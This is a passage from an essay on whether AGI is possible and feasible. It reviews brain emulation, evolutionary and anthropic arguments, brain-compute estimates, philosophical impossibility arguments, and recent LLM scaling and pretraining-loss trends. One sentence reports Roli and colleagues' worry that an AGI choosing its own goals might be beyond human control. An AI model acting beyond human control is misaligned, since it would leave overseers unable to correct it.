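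Minnick and colleagues also tried to teach the fly to avoid an odour by weakening certain synapses whenever a punishment signal arrived. It learned to turn away, even when the punishment had come without the odour. About two-thirds of the neurons that should identify odours were firing when there was nothing to smell, whereas only 5–10% of them respond to an odour in a real fly. Reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength fixed the problem. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump also had no effect on the neuron that drives the jumping muscle until the researchers added an electrical connection that real flies have but the connectome doesn't record.

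We would expect failures like these if the brain is a machine that people have measured incompletely, so they don't count against premise 1. But they are a reason for caution about premise 2. Nobody has yet emulated a fly by the 2025 standard, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

### The evolution argument

Chalmers's second argument is based on evolution and doesn't require anyone to copy a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without miracles. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, because engineers can plan ahead and evolution can't. Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. Birds similarly showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

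The evolutionary argument is persuasive as a case that machine intelligence is possible in principle. It is weaker as a case that machine intelligence will arrive before long, because that step assumes intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* why people can't infer this simply from having evolved themselves. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on most planets with life.

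Whether our existence is evidence depends on how we should reason from it, which is unsettled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main answers with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. A random person is certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads but has only a 1% chance of being there after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so once you learn it, heads and tails are equally likely.

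The evolution argument looks very strong under the self-indication assumption. If intelligence evolves easily, there would be something like 10^1000 times as many observers as if it evolves with difficulty, and no realistic evidence could outweigh that. But the assumption also implies, implausibly, that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves would have to become certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all evolved observers find that they evolved. Evidence about the difficulty then has to come from facts that our existence didn't guarantee.

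Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from humans. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also evolved these abilities on other branches. This makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. It may still have needed such luck earlier, since nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, or later, in getting from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

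Intelligence probably required only a few extremely improbable steps, given how early humans evolved in Earth's habitable period. Suppose it required *n* steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, the chance that they are finished by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Earth might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. The chance of finishing so early is therefore about (4.5/5.6) to the power *n*, which is roughly a fifth for seven steps and about 3 in 10 billion for a hundred. However, the formula doesn't depend on how improbable each step is, so even a single step could have been a one-in-10^1000 fluke.

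Engineers could in theory create intelligence without knowing how to design it, by rerunning evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons were alive at any one time over a billion years of evolution. They calculate that simulating that whole history in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, though their starting figures seem to give at least 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16. At the rate of improvement they assumed, that would rise to about 10^31 in a century. A cleverer search might need far less computation, but they found no good way to estimate how much less.

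AI research has since produced evidence that isn't subject to the selection effect. Humans would be here to observe the field whether it succeeded or failed, so its successes weren't guaranteed in the way our own evolution was. Systems that can prove major theorems make it harder to believe that only a fluke could produce such abilities. These systems learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they don't show that intelligence is easy to find from scratch, but engineers can build on that writing too.

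### How much computing does a brain do?

Even if a computer could do everything a brain does, it might need an impractical amount of hardware. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the requirement. Carlsmith relies most on a method that starts from the brain's roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and imitating a signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

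Carlsmith thinks 10^15 floating-point operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. Neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and Carlsmith warns readers not to put much confidence in the numbers.

Carlsmith's comparison in 2020 was Nvidia's V100, a $10,000 chip that performs about 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10^15 at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. One B200 therefore exceeds the central estimate, 50 would reach the top of the main range, and half a million would reach 10^21.

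To emulate a brain, a computer has to reproduce how the brain works, not just match its performance. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take about 10^19 operations per second and 1–3 petabytes of memory. About 5,000 Nvidia B200 chips could do the arithmetic, but at 192 gigabytes each, it would take between 5,000 and 16,000 to hold the data. AI companies already run more chips than that, but nobody has the brain data to put on them.

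Fast enough hardware is also useless without the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. If the software is a trained neural network, training it takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train. Some forecasters have nonetheless based timelines for AGI on estimates of the brain's computing power.

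The arguments from the brain and from evolution make a strong case that AGI is possible in principle, and they rest on little more than the premise that a physical system produces human intelligence. They don't establish what an AGI would cost or when anyone could build one. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The arguments also don't establish which methods would work. The LLMs that companies now hope to turn into AGI are neither emulated brains nor products of simulated evolution, so their prospects have to be judged on evidence about LLMs themselves.

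## Does any argument show that AGI is impossible?

The human brain is good evidence that a physical system can have general intelligence, so anyone who thinks AGI is impossible has to explain why an artificial system couldn't have it too. Philosophers, biologists and mathematicians have offered several explanations. None rules out a system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, though a few give reasons to doubt particular ways of building one.

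The arguments also differ in how much they would rule out if correct. One applies to every machine, several only to digital computers, and one only to machine learning, the practice of training a system on data. An argument that computers can't be conscious would not show any limit on the work they can do.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check every step. He showed that for any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". A consistent system is one that contains no proof of a contradiction. A proof of Gödel's sentence would lead to a contradiction, so a consistent system contains no such proof, which makes the sentence true.

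The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds different from machines, and Penrose later developed the argument in several books. In outline:

1. Any machine that can do arithmetic is equivalent to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine is equivalent to the mathematician's mind.

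The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's proof shows that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and a system that could do everything a mathematician does would probably be far too complicated for anyone to check. Mathematicians aren't obviously consistent themselves. Gottlob Frege worked for years on a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902.

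Turing made the related point that the argument depends on the machine's making no errors, which is "not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) similarly replies that mathematicians choose the assumptions they reason from, and sometimes choose badly. Nothing in Gödel's theorem stops a machine from doing the same.

Penrose's conclusion was more careful than Lucas's. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded that mathematicians don't find truths by a method they could know to be sound. They might still be following a method too complex for them to know, but Penrose thought this implausible. He also gave another argument, which *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes in part. If I suppose that I am the formal system F, I can see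 that a certain Gödel sentence is true. F together with that supposition can't prove the sentence, so I can't be F. Chalmers traced the argument's flaw to the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound, which leads to a contradiction even if no machine is involved. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) cites further work, notably by Peter Koellner, suggesting that the argument's logical problems can't be fixed.

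Gödel himself allowed that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that can't fully understand its own workings, according to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018). *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, though they disagree about what is wrong with them.

AI's recent work in mathematics doesn't refute Lucas, because Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from finding a proof that exists. But AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that much of the mathematics people want done is well within the limit the theorem sets.

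### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took a different approach, beginning with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Many AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts, and Dreyfus thought human skill worked quite differently:

1. Skilled people rely mostly on know-how gained through bodily practice and on a sense of what matters in a situation.
2. A computer can use only explicit facts and rules.
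3. Rules can't replace know-how, because it takes judgement to apply a rule, and a further rule about how to apply it would take judgement too.
4. So no computer can match human skill.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) credits Dreyfus with identifying an early form of the "frame problem", the difficulty of specifying in advance which facts are relevant to a task.

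Step 2 was roughly true of the programs Dreyfus criticised, but is misleading about neural networks. The chips running a network follow explicit rules for adding and multiplying, but nobody gives the network a rule for recognising a face. Dreyfus later accepted that networks avoided much of the original objection, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs.

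Dreyfus used chess as one example of the gap between programs and people, but he lost to a chess program called Mac Hack in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue won largely by searching through an enormous number of positions, so Dreyfus may still have been right about how people play, but that doesn't support the conclusion that computers can't match human skill. AlphaGo is a harder case for Dreyfus, because it learned to judge Go positions that nobody could evaluate by explicit rules.

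Landgrebe and Smith (2026) still use a version of the argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that practical intelligence operates below the level of consciousness, so no relevant training data could ever exist. But Roli and colleagues, who are also sceptical about AGI, describe how a four-legged robot can learn a fast, steady walk from the forces it senses through its legs. Those force readings are training data about a bodily skill, so such data can exist, though it is much scarcer than text.

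### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The argument is then:

1. By following the rulebook, the person can send out answers as good as a native speaker's.
2. The person doesn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same rules has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
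4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The best-known objection is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the objection think this person would be running a second mind without sharing its understanding. Philosophers remain divided.

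The dispute doesn't need settling here, because Searle starts by granting that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument is about understanding and consciousness, not what a computer can do. He also didn't deny that machines could think. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes Searle's remark that our bodies and brains are machines.

*Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) also concerns only consciousness. It defines consciousness as awareness, and argues that awareness is not an algorithm and so can't run on a Turing machine.

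### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is meant to cover every machine. They set it out in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reconstructed it in eight steps. The core is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
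3. The brain is a complex system, and such models of complex systems are impossible.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Complex systems, in the technical sense used here, depend on context, evolve, and are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one case equals the average across many cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from Ole Peters, who studies the problem in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, because of a few extremely lucky players, while a typical player has about 50 cents.

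Machine learning also depends on averages. Training reduces a system's average error on past examples, but that average reliably predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases from outside any such distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee success in later use.

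Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can work well without one. People also learn from a limited past and then face new situations. Landgrebe and Smith believe that the brain can respond well to these without preparation, and as materialists they can't attribute this to anything non-physical. If a brain can cope without a complete model of the world, we need a reason to think that a machine couldn't. Evolution also produced brains without a mathematical model of them, so engineers probably wouldn't need one either.

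Rapaport objects to step 1 because an AGI would only have to fall within the range of human ability, so a partial model of the brain might be enough. He objects to step 3 because the book contains no mathematical proof of it. Turing, by contrast, proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. The book relies on the limits of existing mathematics and on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whom it cites against the prospect of a mathematical revolution. Some of the complexity scientists it cites actually describe complex systems as algorithmic.

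Landgrebe and Smith respond to the idea that a computer could simulate the brain's physics by pointing out that nobody could measure the starting state of all the brain's particles. They also point out that, although a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, the theorem that proves this doesn't show that training would find the right network. Both points are correct. But they say their position is compatible with the brain's being simulable in principle, so although they speak of impossibility, they are arguing that AGI isn't feasible.

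Their book claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. GPT-4.5 has since passed for a human in a Turing test. That test used limited conversations, so it doesn't show that a network can handle every conversation, but people can't either.

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. They distrust high test scores, partly because of OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which would make models look worse than they were. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions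 from memory, which is a stronger reason to distrust high scores. Leading models scored about 23% on a later test, SWE-bench Pro, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though the later tasks were also harder.

These are good reasons to discount scores on old public tests. They don't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove the month after the prediction, because no proof existed for a model to memorise.

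### A new use for an engine block

An engine block is designed to power a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues call such opportunities affordances, a term from psychology, and argue that only living things can discover new ones:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list an object's uses in advance or deduce one use from another.
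3. An algorithm can only deduce what follows from categories that someone has defined for it.
4. So no algorithm can find truly new uses, and no system that runs only on algorithms can be an AGI.

They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it couldn't tell that this mattered more than the fact that the block had moved to the left. If the solution took several steps, the robot couldn't tell whether it was getting closer, and would succeed only by luck.

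Roli and colleagues think some features of the world matter to a living thing because it has to keep itself alive. Jaeger (2023) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

The weakest step is the claim about algorithms. A fixed set of basic elements doesn't imply a fixed list of things to do with them. English has 26 letters, and nobody could list in advance all the ideas people will express with them. A neural network also forms categories during training that no programmer defined. Roli and colleagues reply that these are still implicit in the training data and in the measure of success the designers chose. But if everything a system discovers counts as implicit in its starting point, no discovery could be evidence against their argument. The same reasoning also seems to apply to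 people, whose ideas depend on their genes and experience.

They also claim that an AI system's output depends only on its inputs, not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the forum thread *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that an LLM's learned weights are such a history, which seems right. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* describes a robot design that would learn affordances from remembered links between actions and sensations. This shows that some roboticists consider the problem computable, but proposing a design doesn't demonstrate that it is.

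Roli and colleagues treat mathematical discovery as another example of insight that algorithms can't have. They quote Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch. AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against this example.

The evidence on goals is less clear. GPT-6 Astra can work out the goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games for itself, but someone else designed the games and set it to play them. That leaves open whether a system could choose its own purposes. It may not need to, because an employee can do valuable work towards an employer's goals.

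Roli and colleagues accept that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities". They also consider the objection that no test could distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing, and concede that in that case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their account of agency explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to prefer the account, but it doesn't identify any task that the imitation couldn't do.

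### A proof about learning from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that AGI is possible in principle. Their claim is that nobody could produce it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proof goes as follows:

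1. To build an AGI by machine learning, Ingenia must use samples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves roughly as people do.
2. Any fast method for this task would also provide a fast way to solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution.
4. So Ingenia's task has no fast solution either.

"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If the running time instead doubled with each extra bit, adding 100 bits would multiply it by about 10^30. Step 3 comes from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara and the standard but unproved assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

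Ingenia's program only has to choose appropriate behaviours slightly more often than random picking would. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate in each situation, for example, it has to succeed slightly more than 1% of the time. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver can draw *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. It must determine whether some program below a certain length always gives the right label or no program below that length does noticeably better than guessing. The solver knows that one of these is true.

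Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two problems by feeding these strings and labels to Ingenia's method as if they were situations and behaviours. They run the method several times and test each resulting program on new strings. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise one almost certainly doesn't. A fast method for Ingenia's task would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 3.

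Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in step 2. Ingenia's method was supposed to work on human behaviour, but the proof uses it on strings and labels that could follow almost any pattern. For example, the labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless at predicting those labels, because human behaviour has far more structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

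Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replace human behaviour. The proof would then imply that no system can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks were doing it well by 2012. The same reasoning would make it infeasible to learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

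The appendix to the proof, which Guerzhoy quotes, requires Ingenia's method to work "regardless of the distribution". This fixes step 2 but makes step 1 false, because building an AGI doesn't require a method that can learn every possible pattern. A defender could instead argue that some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as the hardest strings, since people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including hash functions. Guerzhoy replies that such behaviour might become learnable if the training data included people's intermediate steps or program code for the same algorithms.

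Any repaired proof would also have to show that no computer could have suitable inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learning method better at finding some patterns than others. Children learn a language from far fewer examples than an LLM needs, presumably because their brains are suited to the task. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* feasible to learn, so that question remains open.

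van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing AI systems as unlike people, even in single abilities such as language, reasoning or perception. That could be true without preventing AGI, which has to do people's cognitive work but doesn't have to do it as they would. AlphaGo beat the best human players partly with moves that few of them would have considered.

### An AGI that cannot always be right

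Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, don't argue that AGI is impossible. They argue that it couldn't both answer every question and always be right:

1. An AGI must try to reason consistently, which means giving a correct answer to a problem however someone words it.
2. For some simple kinds of problem, any computer program that accepts every wording and always answers will get infinitely many questions wrong.
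3. So an AGI that runs on a computer and never gives a wrong answer must sometimes answer "I don't know".

One of their examples is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver the drug at different rates. The problem is to choose how long each treatment lasts so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is two seconds of the faster treatment and none of the slower one.

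The problem becomes much harder if the question gives each rate as a computer program that calculates it to more and more digits. Suppose the two rates match for the first million digits. If they are equal, any split of the dose between the treatments is right, but if they differ at the next digit, only one answer is. A system that always answers has to stop checking at some point. Bastounis and colleagues show how to use the system's own code to build a question that the system will answer incorrectly. For a system written in the programming language MATLAB, the question needs to be at most 3,300 characters longer than the system's program.

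The paradox is that a specialised program can solve all these problems if each one comes in a single fixed wording, but any program that attempts every wording will make errors. No second program can detect those errors with better than coin-flip accuracy on every question. However, a program can work for a set time and then either give a correct answer with a proof or give up.

This limits how far an AI system can be trusted, but it doesn't prevent one from matching people, who also make mistakes and couldn't compare endless strings of digits. The constructed questions would be enormous for a large AI system, so users would be unlikely to ask one by accident. Bastounis and colleagues say that systems will fail on some shorter questions too, and they found that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced made mistakes on ordinary versions of the treatment problem. But a better model might avoid those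 mistakes.

### What would still be possible?

Even if each argument succeeded against its target, most would leave room for some kind of AGI.

| Argument | Target | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Digital computers | A device using physics that no algorithm can capture |
| Dreyfus | Digital computers, especially rule-based programs | On the later version, a learning system with a humanlike body and needs |
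| Searle | Consciousness only | Any AGI defined by the work it can do |
| Landgrebe and Smith | All machines | Nothing that people could engineer |
| Roli and colleagues | Digital computers, including robots they control | A machine made of living cells |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Machine learning | A system built without learning from samples of behaviour, such as a brain emulation |
| Bastounis and colleagues | Digital computers that always answer and are never wrong | An AGI that makes mistakes or sometimes gives up |

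Some of the concerns behind these arguments still bear on feasibility. A system trained on past data may fail when conditions change, and nobody can test it on future conditions. The biases of today's learning methods may suit text and mathematics better than work that depends on physical skill, for which there is less data. These are serious engineering problems, but their difficulty depends on the method and the task, so a general argument can't settle whether people will solve them.

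If Roli and colleagues' arguments from biology are right, an AGI would have to be something like an organism, which maintains itself and has needs of its own, and nobody could save it as a file of weights. They suggest that engineers might build one from biological cells, but they worry that an AGI that chose its own goals might be beyond human control.

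## Can present methods get there?

No general argument rules AGI out, so whether it can be built depends on the methods used. The companies trying to build it rely mainly on LLMs. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes these models' progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and agent software. In March 2025 Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

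### Four ways to improve a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text and code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these predictions are scored. The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a score of about 0.7, and 5% gives about 3.0. The average score over many tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

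OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the other training methods mostly harness what the model has already learned this way. Predicting well can take a lot of understanding, which makes this view more plausible. For example, a system that has worked out what is wrong with a program will find it easier to predict the line of code that fixes it.

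Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The grader is often a program that checks an answer or runs the model's code. That works well for mathematics and software, but nobody can check a business strategy in a few seconds. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the time the first of these models came out in 2024. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

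A finished model can also do better if it gets more computation for each question, either to reason for longer or to make several attempts. If it solves a problem 20% of the time, ten independent attempts will include a correct solution about 89% of the time. But someone or something has to recognise the correct one, so this method also works best where checking is easy.

Agent software, also called a "harness", runs the model in a loop and lets it use tools such as a web browser, a code editor and a file of notes. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge.

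### What a scaling law predicts

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, data and parameters. CoRecursive, a programming podcast, uses their charts to explain why simply adding more chips worked. For compute, the law has this form:

loss = *a* × (compute)^−*b*

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to trained models, and *b* was about 0.05 in the 2020 work. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% cut. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what remains. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Later versions of the law add a floor that the loss can't go below, since nobody could predict every word of a text they hadn't read.

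The law gives developers some confidence that a larger training run will produce a better predictor, but they can't use it to forecast what that predictor will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in November that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Loss began to fall much faster in 2026

Yudkowsky was responding to Pachocki's article, which published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures this loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. This means the geometric average of the probabilities a model gave to the right tokens rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The model at 0.76 was the one that began producing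 what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics, though the increase in probability looks small. OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a rapid run of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, the absolute falls should instead get smaller each year, because if compute grows by a constant percentage, loss also falls by a constant percentage.

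The earlier period was unusually slow, though. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reinforcement learning and reasoning. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, gw says, it applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity within a few months.

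If gw is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but it should continue if AI is speeding up the research itself. OpenAI's record covers less than a year of the faster trend, too little to tell which is happening. The catching-up account seems the better default because it relies only on events that people outside OpenAI already knew about.

The measurements may also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* somewhat eases the concern about code. Among 19 models with public weights, the main result changed little whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

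### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and replied to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve but cautioned that loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, including each model's score on an index of overall capability:

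| OpenAI model | Reasoning model? | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but both reasoning models scored higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140, though they had nearly equal losses.

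Ivanov estimated how much of the overall progress comes from outside pretraining. Among the 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed level of loss, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. About half of their progress would therefore have continued even if pretraining had not improved, although the margin of error runs from 35% to 75%, and the leading companies' private models might differ.

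Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which new algorithms work.

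The contributions of better algorithms and more compute are hard to separate because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to do as well. The new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But in a run of only 10^25 operations, the old algorithms might need just 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference comes from the larger run. Davidson guesses that this effect is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

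### Chips, electricity and text

The biggest companies could easily complete a training run of 10^26 operations. About 16,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips could do it in three months if they averaged 40% of their top speed. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, the run would use about 0.07 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with the roughly 485 terawatt-hours the world's data centres used in 2025.

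The number of chips doesn't look like the main obstacle to running an AGI. The chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a leading model at once, according to an Epoch estimate that Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8. Working around the clock, these copies would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, which would be an enormous workforce if the models could do people's jobs. Chips are in short supply because companies also want them for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Running an AGI is also getting cheaper, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year.

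Electricity could limit how quickly compute grows. In November the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. It expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. If chips became no more efficient, doubling the electricity would double the compute, which would reduce loss by only about 3% under the 2020 scaling law. More efficient chips and better algorithms would have to provide most of the improvement.

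Text may be the scarcest of the three. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta had already trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. Developers can generate more training material, but its quality is easiest to judge in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

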